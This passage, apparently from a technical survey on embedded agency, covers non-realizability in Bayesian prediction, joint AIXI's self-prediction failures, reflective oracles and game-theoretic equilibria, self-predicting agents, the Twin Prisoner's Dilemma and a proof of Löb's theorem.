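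Demski and Garrabrant write that without realizability, an agent's posterior can oscillate forever and its probabilities may not be calibrated, meaning that things it considers 90 percent likely may not happen 90 percent of the time. A fair coin can produce both failures. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses with equal priors, that the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and that it lands heads 10 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. Three more heads than tails make the odds 729 to 1, and three more tails than heads reverse them. With a fair coin, the lead will keep switching between heads and tails, so the agent will be almost sure of one false hypothesis, then the other, without end. Most of its forecasts will be close to 90 or 10 percent, even though heads comes up half the time.

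The loss guarantee holds throughout, so the mixture's total loss is never more than one bit above that of the better hypothesis. But both hypotheses lose about 1.74 bits per toss in the long run, so the mixture does too, while always predicting 50 percent would lose only 1 bit per toss. The guarantee limits the agent's loss only relative to its own hypotheses, which is of little use if they are all poor.

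According to Demski and Garrabrant, the agent's estimates of averages can also be arbitrarily bad, and so can its estimates of hidden variables, which it never observes directly. Suppose a scale reads two kilograms too heavy but is exact under every one of the agent's hypotheses. The agent may predict each reading perfectly and still always be wrong about the weight. It may also get causes wrong. If falling barometers cause storms under all its hypotheses, it can forecast storms well but may try to prevent one by holding the needle still.

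The barometer shows why good predictions don't guarantee good actions. The loss bound compares forecasters who all see the same evidence, but agents that act differently see different evidence. An agent that never opens a certain door can predict everything it sees without ever learning what is behind the door. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter proves bounds that cover decisions as well as forecasts. He assumes that the true distribution is among the hypotheses, which is likely to be false for an embedded agent, and that decisions don't influence the environment, which is false for any agent that acts on its world.

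Existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. One of them shows that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, which is almost true by definition. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains rationality only by making the agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. They accept that nobody can run AIXI, since a theory can be useful without being a program. Realizability is compatible with self-prediction. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that predict their own actions and still converge on the truth if realizability holds, though ensuring that it holds for a wide class of universes takes a reflective oracle.

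### Conditioning on an action the agent will not take

Suppose Emmy has manageable hypotheses and one of them is true. In the five-and-ten problem, she is certain that she will take the five-dollar bill. Let $A$ be "I take the ten" and $B$ be "I end up with ten dollars". Her probability for $A$ is 0, and "$A$ and $B$" can't be more probable than $A$, so

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

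She may know exactly how the bills work, but the formula gives her no value for the ten, and so no reason to take it. AIXI does not have this problem because it never divides by the probability of an action.

A logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code must be certain of what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant add that giving up omniscience doesn't remove the problem, because a less perfect reasoner may also work out what it is about to do.

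A little uncertainty makes the division possible but may not make the answer sensible. Suppose Emmy gives a probability of one in a million to taking the ten, and all of it comes from worlds in which a hardware fault moves her arm. In those worlds she drops the bill nine times in ten. Then $P(B \mid A) = 0.1$, so taking the ten is worth one dollar on average, and she takes the five. The agent that feared cosmic rays made the same mistake. It persists because Emmy never takes the ten on purpose, so she sees nothing that would correct her estimate. Uncertainty about her situation doesn't help much either. If she is 95 percent sure that she faces the five-and-ten problem, and certain that she would take the five in it, that 95 percent adds nothing to $P(A)$, so her estimate of $P(B \mid A)$ depends entirely on the other 5 percent.

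People can hold equally strange beliefs without harm. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who takes the ten dollars and wonders what would have made her take the five. She might conclude, absurdly, that she would have to be blind, but she still has the ten. A formal agent can instead take the five, know that it does, and hold its absurd beliefs about taking the ten. Forcing the agent to try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, would give it real evidence, though this has its own problems.

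### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to put AIXI inside its own hypotheses. Their joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1 x_1 a_2 x_2 \ldots$, as if one process had generated all of it. Other researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but had not proved it. If $H$ is the history before step $t$, the agent's forecast for the next percept is

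$$\xi(x_t \mid H a_t) = \sum_h \frac{w_h\,h(H a_t)}{\xi(H a_t)}\; h(x_t \mid H a_t).$$

The universal distribution gives every finite history some probability, so $\xi(H a_t)$ is never zero and the 0/0 problem doesn't arise. The fraction is hypothesis $h$'s current weight. In AIXI this weight depends only on how well $h$ predicted the percepts, but in joint AIXI it also depends on how well $h$ predicted the actions, including the one under consideration.

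Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent goes left with probability 0.9, and going left pays off with probability 0.2. Under the second, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. AIXI would average the two payoff probabilities and get 0.5. When Joint AIXI considers going left, it raises the first hypothesis's weight to 0.9 and gets $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$. It treats its own action as evidence about the world, which is the central idea of evidential decision theory. This is useful if the world contains copies of the agent, but misleading if the link between action and payoff is an accident of the hypotheses.

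Joint AIXI can't satisfy realizability because of its own behaviour. Its hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approximate their probabilities from below with estimates that never decrease. To choose an action, joint AIXI must find the one with the highest expected reward under the mixture of all these hypotheses. This is harder than computing any one of them, since two actions may be so close in value that no finite approximation can show which is better. Joint AIXI also doesn't sample its actions from its beliefs. So even in a trivially simple world, its hypotheses need not include the process that produces the history. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about the actions, so they analyse the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

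### The environment that copies

In the simplest test, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same digit as a reward. If the agent outputs 1, 0, 0, 1, the history is 11 00 00 11. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would soon learn to predict every second digit, but they prove that Solomonoff's predictor fails to learn this for some sequences.

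The predictor's probabilities that the next digit is 0 or 1 add up to less than 1, because some programs print a few digits and then halt or run forever without printing more. The remainder is the probability that the sequence ends. Lattimore and colleagues construct strings after which this remainder is close to 1.

1. Choose a number $n$ and start with an empty string.
2. Approximate the predictor's probabilities ever more closely. Whenever adding some digit would give a string with a probability above $2^{-n}$, add the other digit.
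3. Each addition gives up more than $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the additions must come to an end. At that point, each of the two possible continuations has a probability of at most $2^{-n}$.

The string itself is fairly probable, because a short program that contains $n$ can follow this recipe. Writing down $n$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so the string has a probability of at least about $1/n^2$. For $n = 30$, ignoring constant factors, this bound is 1/900, while the two continuations together have a probability of at most $2^{-29}$. The predictor therefore assigns a probability of less than two in a million to another digit following.

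Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings together and then double every digit. Programs that stopped at the end of a string now have counterparts that stop just after an action, before the percept that copies it. The predictor repeatedly assigns more than some fixed probability to the percept never arriving. Wyeth and Hutter deduce that, for such a sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. Its log loss on the percepts grows without limit, while the rule "the percept copies the action" has no loss.

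This doesn't contradict the guarantee of bounded loss, because that guarantee is about forecasts of complete histories and the copying rule forecasts only the percepts. Adding a forecast of the actions, such as that they are fair coin flips, would complete it but add a loss of one bit per action. The mixture can match that total by predicting the actions better and the percepts worse. AIXI doesn't have to predict its own actions, so its loss on the percepts stays within a fixed number of bits of the copying rule's.

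The failure is milder than it sounds, because the predictor wrongly expects the world to end but doesn't come to expect the wrong percept. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct digit always stays above some positive constant, and that one could still predict by choosing the likelier digit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, think the failure occurs only for some versions of the universal distribution.

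### What normalising repairs

Normalising divides each digit's probability by the sum of the two digits' probabilities, which leaves no probability for the sequence ending. If the predictor gives 0.30 to the correct percept, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.69 to an ending, the normalised probability of the correct percept is $0.30/0.31$, or about 97 percent. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if a computable rule fixes the digits at certain positions, the probability that the normalised predictor gives those digits converges to 1, whatever happens at the other positions. This surprised them because, as far as they knew, no other result about Solomonoff's predictor depended on normalising it.

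Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to joint AIXI, with the percepts as the fixed digits and the actions as the arbitrary ones. The normalised version learns to predict any deterministic environment that its hypotheses could describe and that never stops sending percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The proof doesn't cover environments that involve chance. Lattimore and colleagues left that case open, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to it. So nobody knows whether an adversary's choice of actions could prevent joint AIXI from learning an environment that copies its action nine times in ten.

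The original proof also relied on an unpublished result, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of it. They give their own proof, with error bounds. The error at a step is the probability that the normalised predictor assigns to the wrong digit. The squares of these errors have a finite sum, so the errors shrink to zero. But the sum of the errors themselves can grow without limit, though very slowly, even if the digit to predict is always 0. If the predictor instead takes the inputs as given, as AIXI does with its actions, the sum stays below about $0.69k$ plus a constant, where $k$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule. Predicting its own actions as well can therefore make an agent somewhat less accurate about everything else, even after normalising.

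All these failures require special sequences of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter stress that joint AIXI may never produce them. In the copying environment, an agent that wants reward has good reason to output 1 forever. That history is computable, and even the unnormalised predictor learns computable sequences quickly. The sequences that cause failures are necessarily uncomputable, but joint AIXI might still produce them because its choices may be uncomputable too. It is unknown whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

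Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that stays closer to AIXI. It turns each hypothesis about complete histories into an environment, then weights these environments only by how well they predict percepts. This mixture gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's own mixture gives it, so it learns the copying environment. Within each hypothesis, an action can still be evidence about the world, but the action no longer shifts weight from one hypothesis to another. The agent's choices remain harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, and removing that mismatch requires hypotheses as powerful as the agent.

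## Can a reflective oracle give a Bayesian agent consistent beliefs about itself?

Giving an agent more powerful hypotheses usually makes the agent more powerful too, so its hypotheses still cannot describe it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes this problem for programs that can consult a deterministic oracle, a device that always gives the same answer to the same question. No program in this larger set can compute the set's best predictor. A stronger oracle makes that predictor computable, but it also adds new programs to the set, and no program in the expanded set can compute its best predictor.

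A reflective oracle stops this regress by answering some questions at random. An agent that consults one can have hypotheses as powerful as itself, including hypotheses about agents that are reasoning about it.

### The liar program

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle $O$. A question to the oracle consists of a program $M$ and a fraction $p$, and means roughly "Does $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is reflective if it meets two conditions for every program $M$ that is sure to finish with a 0 or a 1:

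$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p) = 1) = 1$$

$$P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p) = 0) = 1$$

Here $P(M=1)$ is the probability that $M$ outputs 1 when it runs with the same oracle. If that probability is exactly $p$, neither condition applies and the oracle may answer at random, with any bias. It randomises independently each time, even if a program repeats its question.

A program can use quining to include its own code in a query to the oracle. Let $L$ be a program that queries the oracle on whether $L$ outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability $x$, then $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$.

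- If $x$ is below one half, $L$ outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then say yes for certain, so $x$ would have to be 1.
- If $x$ is above one half, $L$ outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then say no for certain, so $x$ would have to be 0.
- If $x$ is exactly one half, $L$ outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither condition applies, so there is no contradiction.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) observes that every reflective oracle therefore has to answer this question by flipping a fair coin. Other thresholds need a biased coin. If a program asks about a threshold of 0.7 and does the opposite of what the oracle answers, the oracle has to answer yes 30 percent of the time, and the program then outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

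An agent can find any program's probability to whatever accuracy it likes by asking about one half, then about one quarter or three quarters, and so on. But it can never establish that the probability is exactly one half. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain that this small imprecision is what keeps the paradox out. An agent that resolves to do the opposite of whatever it expects can thus have an accurate forecast of its own action, though only a forecast of 50 percent. (Logical inductors resist such paradoxes in a similar way, without an oracle.)

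Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. A version of the conditions for programs that may run forever requires the oracle to answer yes for every $p$ below 0.3 and no for every $p$ above 0.5. The oracle switches from yes to no somewhere in between, and an agent can treat the switching point as the program's probability of outputting 1. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, which removes the leftover probability that made joint AIXI expect its percepts to stop.

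### Why such an oracle exists

For the liar program alone, one can plot the correct response against the oracle's probability of saying yes. The correct response is 1 when that probability is below one half and 0 when it is above. At exactly one half, every response from 0 to 1 is acceptable, so the graph has a vertical segment there. An oracle is consistent where the graph crosses the diagonal, on which the probability and the response are equal. The vertical segment crosses the diagonal, whereas a graph that jumped from 1 to 0 would miss it.

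Fallenstein and colleagues extend this argument to all questions at once. Each candidate they consider assigns every question a probability that the oracle says yes, and every program, at each stage of its run, a probability that it ends up outputting 1. They then define which candidates count as acceptable revisions of a given one.

1. If a program's number is above $p$, the revised oracle says yes to the question about $p$. If it is below $p$, the revised oracle says no. If they are equal, any probability is acceptable.
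2. If a program's next step is ordinary computation, its revised number is the number of the stage that follows.
3. If the next step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, the revised number is the average over the two stages that may follow, weighted by their probabilities.
4. If the program has finished, its revised number is its output.

A reflective oracle is a candidate that is an acceptable revision of itself. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. The theorem requires that every candidate has at least one acceptable revision, that any mixture of two acceptable revisions of the same candidate is also acceptable, and that acceptability is preserved in the limit. The oracle must be able to randomise to meet the second requirement. If it could only answer yes or no, both answers might be acceptable, but it could not mix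 them.

### Finding one by trial and error

Leike and colleagues give a method for finding an oracle, which the fixed-point argument does not. They list all possible questions in order. At stage $k$, their algorithm tests tables of answers to the first $k$ questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. To test a table, it runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and checks whether their outputs so far violate a condition. If the table passes, the algorithm tries to extend it to $k+1$ questions. If no extension passes, it backtracks.

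The search never runs out of tables to try, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers always gives tables that pass. Each table has only finitely many extensions, so the algorithm can backtrack to any given stage only finitely often. Its answers therefore converge to a reflective oracle. But someone watching the search can't tell whether the current answer to a question will last, so the oracle is limit-computable without being computable.

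Leike and colleagues prove that the limit-computable reflective oracle can't be used to tell which programs halt, even though it reports on the outputs of programs. They assume, for contradiction, that some program could use the oracle to decide halting correctly more than half the time.

1. Asking the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with probability above one half would turn its usually correct verdicts into certain ones.
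2. A certain test for halting could tell whether the search above will ever again change an answer by much. A program could then calculate how the oracle will answer a question without putting the question to it.
3. A new liar program could calculate the oracle's probability of saying yes about it, and do the opposite of the likelier answer. No step of this involves chance, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1.
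4. The oracle must then answer for certain, and the liar contradicts it.

The original liar was harmless only because it had to ask the oracle, and so received a random answer.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

If an agent's hypotheses are all the programs that may consult a particular reflective oracle, then some predictor $\xi^O$ that consults the same oracle is one of these hypotheses. It also dominates every hypothesis in the set, so the usual guarantee of bounded loss holds.

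Kusum uses this to settle, for agents with an oracle, a question that remains open for joint AIXI: can a predictor of whole histories learn an environment that copies its action nine times in ten, even if an adversary chooses the actions? For joint AIXI, completing the copying rule with coin-flip forecasts of the actions cost one bit per action. An oracle makes a cheaper choice available, because a hypothesis may consult the predictor itself. Let $\nu$ be the hypothesis that follows the copying rule for percepts and repeats $\xi^O$'s own forecasts for actions. The two then do equally well on every action, which leaves only the percepts:

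$$\sum_{t \le n} \log_2 \frac{\nu(x_t \mid H_t a_t)}{\xi^O(x_t \mid H_t a_t)} \;\leq\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

Here $H_t$ is the history before action $a_t$, and $w_\nu$ is the weight of the hypothesis. If $w_\nu$ is $2^{-20}$, the copying rule can outperform the predictor by at most 20 bits in total, no matter who chooses the actions. Kusum proves that the predictor's probabilities almost surely approach the rule's probabilities, which here are 0.9 and 0.1.

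### Choosing with an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues also show how an agent can act on an oracle's answers. In the five-and-ten problem, let the five be worth 0.5 and the ten be worth 1. The agent writes a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{ten}) - u(\text{five}) + 1}{2} = \frac{1 - 0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75,$$

and asks the oracle whether $E$ outputs 1 with probability above one half. The answer is yes, so it takes the ten. If the two bills were worth the same, the probability would be exactly one half and the oracle's random answer would choose between them. In a more complicated world, $E$ would simulate the environment to get these values, and the environment could contain other agents that are consulting the oracle about this one. Asking the oracle about $E$ avoids the endless loop that would result if the agents tried to run each other.

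This doesn't explain where the two values come from. Fallenstein and colleagues assume the agent already has a program that gives the outcome of each action, which is the function that Alexei has and Emmy lacks. The oracle helps her evaluate this function in a world that contains other reasoners, but doesn't provide it.

A reflective oracle lets the agent treat other players as ordinary parts of the world. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is stable, because the loser would have foreseen the result and switched. With a reflective oracle, each player asks the oracle which side is better for it. If the first player favoured heads even slightly, the second would always play tails. The first would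 then always play tails too, which contradicts its favouring heads. The only consistent outcome is that both play heads exactly half the time.

This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. They also show how to turn a finite list of questions into a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers, provided that the questions' programs consult the oracle only about questions on the list, and only a limited number of times. For three questions whose programs each consult the oracle at most twice, the game would need 15 players. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore answer the questions on such a list in place of the oracle.

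### The grain-of-truth problem

The players in Matching Pennies knew each other's programs, but a player who doesn't know them has to learn how the others behave. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to how the others actually behave. This condition, called the grain of truth, is hard to meet because the best reply to a wide range of strategies tends to be more complicated than any strategy in the range. If each player considers such a range and plays its best reply, none of them has considered the strategies the others are using.

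Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other defects, then defect forever". The best reply to any beliefs about such strategies has the same form, so both players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, some best replies fall outside the set.

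John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, including Matching Pennies, no set of strategies meets all of four conditions.

1. The players learn to predict each other.
2. The set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
3. Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.
4. For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set contains a deterministic strategy whose every action has more than some fixed probability under the randomising one.

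Wyeth and colleagues show that strategies computable with a reflective oracle avoid this result by failing the fourth condition. Given a numbered list of all the programs that use the oracle, one randomising strategy checks in round $t$ what program number $t$ would do, then does the opposite. Any deterministic program in the set therefore takes an action, in the round matching its number, to which the randomising strategy gives probability zero.

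Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty in 2001. Rational players of Matching Pennies randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. If someone shifts the payoffs by tiny random amounts, exact ties have probability zero, so the players stop randomising. A player who had learned to predict the other would then exploit that knowledge, so the players can't be both rational and good at prediction. Wyeth and colleagues reply that payoffs in their setting can't be shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also restore a tie, because the way it fills in the probabilities of programs that never finish affects what the players believe. This answers the objection, but the exact ties depend on the oracle, so players who had learned about each other without one could not count on them.

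Leike and colleagues constructed a set that contains all computable strategies and also the best replies to beliefs about the set itself. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, found that it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They fill the gap by constructing a strategy in the set that dominates all the others and having each player use it to forecast every opponent. They then prove that Bayesian players who know the repeated game and see every move eventually play almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy. The players needn't know that their opponents are Bayesian, which Leike and colleagues had thought necessary. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing each side about half the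 time.

### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth does not guarantee that players will reach an equilibrium if they also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players of Matching Pennies who don't know the rules or even that they have an opponent. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first player wins two rounds in three, so the second would do better to copy its pattern with the sides reversed. But each player starts out almost certain that departing from its routine would mean getting no further reward. Since even the second player wins a third of the time, neither takes the risk. They never reach an equilibrium, even though both give the truth some probability and correctly predict what they will see if they carry on.

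Thompson sampling gets players out of such routines. An agent that uses it picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were certain, and then picks again. If the second player gives a probability of one in a thousand to hypotheses in which playing tails is safe and worthwhile, it will pick one of them about once in every thousand draws. It then plays tails and learns that nothing terrible happens. The agent sticks with each hypothesis until the remaining rewards count for only a small fraction of what they did when it picked the hypothesis. If each round counts for 90 percent as much as the one before and the fraction is a tenth, that takes 22 rounds. The fraction shrinks over time, so the agent sticks with later hypotheses for longer.

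Leike and colleagues prove that, in any computable game, the probability that each player of this kind is playing a nearly best reply converges to 1, however small the allowed shortfall from the best reply. The players' strategies are limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that the players need not know of each other's existence at first. Each player's prior must sum to 1, because otherwise the player may draw no hypothesis.

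The convergence result here does not cover how players would respond to situations that never arise, since they cannot learn about them. It also compares an agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. If trying tails really did end all rewards, a player that tried it would count as optimal from then on, because no action could earn it any more reward. A Bayesian agent that refuses to experiment can lose a lot of reward in a harmless world, but it is safer in a world with traps.

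### An agent that predicts itself

The agents described so far predict each other but plan their own actions, as AIXI does. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions, as self-reflective AIXI does, but keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about its environment. Their analysis assumes that the agent's actual policy is among its hypotheses, but they gave no set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues provide one, the set of all programs with access to a reflective oracle. The agent can include all these programs among its hypotheses, and its own policy is one of them if it compares its actions by asking the oracle, as in the five-and-ten problem.

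Like joint AIXI, Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI never has to divide by zero. But this doesn't settle what it will expect from actions it has learned it almost never takes. Wyeth asks what would happen if such an agent read its own source code, and treats the behaviour of very small action probabilities as an open problem.

The swimmer from "Sink or swim" shows how much can go wrong. Suppose staying on the first island is worth 6, reaching the second is worth 10 and drowning is worth 0. The swimmer is 99 percent sure that it works as designed and so would swim once in the water. It gives the remaining 1 percent to a fault that makes it act at random, so that it would jump half the time and, if it jumped, swim half the time.

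Suppose that the swimmer, when working as designed, stays on the island. When it considers jumping, it must rule out the hypothesis that it works as designed, because under that hypothesis it would not jump. That leaves only the hypothesis of a fault, under which jumping is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. Staying is worth 6, so it stays, as it expected. Now suppose instead that the swimmer, when working as designed, jumps. Then jumping is hardly any evidence of a fault and is worth almost 10, so it jumps. Both patterns are consistent, and greater confidence that it works as designed doesn't rule out staying, the worse of the two.

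Wyeth tried to prove a theorem that would rule this out, in a deterministic environment, for any agent sufficiently sure that it will keep choosing as self-reflective AIXI does. The proof fails because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. He thinks a "cooperative" reflective oracle, chosen from the many that exist, might make a repair possible, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The swimmer example suggests why the choice of oracle could matter, because both patterns are consistent and something else has to select the better one.

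### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Self-prediction also changes how an agent treats its copies. Suppose two copies of an agent play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with these payoffs for the first copy:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Let $q$ be the agent's probability that its twin makes the same choice, and suppose $q$ does not depend on which choice the agent considers. Cooperating is then worth $3q$ on average, and defecting is worth $q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$. Cooperating is better if $3q > 5 - 4q$, which means $q > 5/7$, or about 71 percent. With $q = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. Evidential decision theory compares actions this way and chooses the one that would be the best news to learn one had taken.

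A causal decision theorist objects that the agent's choice doesn't affect its twin's, so the twin has the same probability $c$ of cooperating whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth $3c$, while defecting is worth $5c + (1-c) = 1 + 4c$, which is always greater. On this view, someone who cooperates because it would be good news is like someone who avoids the doctor because a visit would be evidence of illness. Fallenstein and colleagues' causal agents would both defect, since mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and each would get 1.

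Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential reasoning. Their embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about universes that contain them, so a choice to cooperate can be evidence that similar agents will cooperate too. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, as two copies of one AI model do, or because they have found the same solution to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that a simplicity-weighted prior favours such similarities. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to write down, describing two copies in a universe takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000.

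The argument from simplicity is a good reason to believe that similar agents choose alike, so it supports a high value of $q$. But a causal theorist could accept the argument and still defect, because the dispute is about whether $q$ belongs in the calculation. She may be 90 percent sure that her twin will match her and still think that only the effects of her choice should count.

An evidential agent may also stop cooperating as it learns about itself. Suppose it has become almost certain that both twins will cooperate, so cooperating is worth about 3. To evaluate defecting, it has to rely on the unlikely hypotheses that predict it will defect. If $r$ is the probability, under those hypotheses, that its twin also defects, defecting is worth $r + 5(1-r) = 5 - 4r$. Cooperation is stable only if this is less than 3, which requires $r > 1/2$. If most of the remaining probability is on a private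 malfunction, which would leave the twin cooperating, the agent expects nearly 5 from defecting. Even twins with identical code may choose differently if they both act on the oracle's random answers, because the oracle randomises separately for each question.

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent does as well as it can given how similar the agents really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each does as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and about how its actions correlate with those of others. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle again provides, converge to approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium. But the agents' beliefs about actions they never take may be wrong, so convergence doesn't guarantee that twins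 will cooperate.

### Whose oracle?

All these results assume that the agents consult the same oracle, although many different reflective oracles exist. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each must keep left or right. They pass safely if they choose the same side and crash otherwise. This game has three Nash equilibria, in which both keep left, both keep right, or each picks a side with a fair coin. There is a reflective oracle for each equilibrium. Two drivers who share an oracle play one of these equilibria, but if one driver's oracle corresponds to keeping left and the other's to keeping right, they crash, even though each is consistent relative to their own oracle.

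Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to justify for a single agent that predicts itself, because the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and the world. They add that convergence should still hold if the world never uses an oracle, as long as the agent's hypotheses include that world.

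The search by Leike and colleagues is less help to an embedded agent, whose world includes the agent and therefore also whatever device answers its questions. The search eventually approaches the right answers, but an agent that has to act by a deadline can't know whether the answers it has by then are right.

### Is an unbounded agent embedded?

Demski and Garrabrant treat being smaller than the world as part of being embedded, so on their view an agent with unlimited computing power is not embedded. Fallenstein and colleagues find such agents useful for separating the difficulties of being part of the world from those of limited computing power. If an idealised agent that is only part of its world still has a problem, limited computing power can't be the cause. The swimmer, for example, has unlimited computing power but still misjudges an action because it never takes that action.

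Wyeth also thinks that some problems of embeddedness, such as the risk that the environment corrupts the agent's code, are unrelated to computational limits. But he worries that a theory of unbounded embedded agents may be a "theory of nothing", because a world with limited computing power can contain only limited agents, and the theory would describe none of them.

If an embedded agent is one that is part of the environment it models, then self-reflective AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues qualify, even though nobody could build them. Reflective AIXI is a borderline case because its hypotheses leave out its own policy. A theory of such agents can explain why an agent with an oracle does well among others with the same oracle, but we can't use it to work out whether a real robot with one second left to decide should keep thinking.

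One could try to apply the theory to real agents by studying what happens as their computing power grows without limit. Wyeth notes that the result may depend on how fast an agent's power grows compared with its environment's. The agent may eventually be able to simulate its whole environment if its power grows faster, but it will always have to guess if its power grows more slowly.

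## Can an agent reason about itself by proof alone?

A reflective oracle can give an agent consistent beliefs about itself, but no physical machine can contain one. A proof search can run on an ordinary computer, which lists strings of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a valid proof, and stops at some limit. Whatever the agent proves about itself and its world is as certain as its axioms. The search is slow, but a deeper difficulty comes from the logician Martin Löb's 1955 theorem about what a system can prove about its own proofs.

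### Löb's theorem

Suppose a mathematician doesn't know whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true. It still seems safe for her to claim that if her axioms prove it, then it is true. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses this example to show why she should hope that her axioms don't prove that claim. By Löb's theorem, if her axioms prove the claim, they also prove the Riemann Hypothesis itself, even if it is false.

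The usual setting is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode formulas and proofs, so some statements about numbers amount to statements about what PA proves. Two symbols keep the levels apart. We write $\vdash P$ when we claim, from outside, that PA proves $P$. The sentence $\Box P$ belongs to arithmetic itself, so PA can use it in proofs, and it means that some number encodes a proof of $P$. Löb's theorem is then

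$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

Its proof relies on three facts, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb Conditions.

- If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.
- PA proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is the conclusion.
- PA proves that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.

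The proof also uses a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma, a relative of quining, gives a sentence $\psi$ that PA proves equivalent to $\Box\psi \to P$, that is, "if this sentence is provable, then $P$". Now assume that PA proves $\Box P \to P$.

1. If $\psi$ is provable, so is the sentence equivalent to it. PA therefore proves $\Box\psi \to \Box(\Box\psi \to P)$.
2. If $\psi$ is provable, then $\Box\psi$ is provable too. Together with step 1, this gives $\Box\psi \to \Box P$.
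3. By assumption, $\Box P \to P$. So PA proves $\Box\psi \to P$.
4. But $\Box\psi \to P$ is equivalent to $\psi$, so PA has proved $\psi$.
5. PA therefore also proves $\Box\psi$, and by step 3 it proves $P$.

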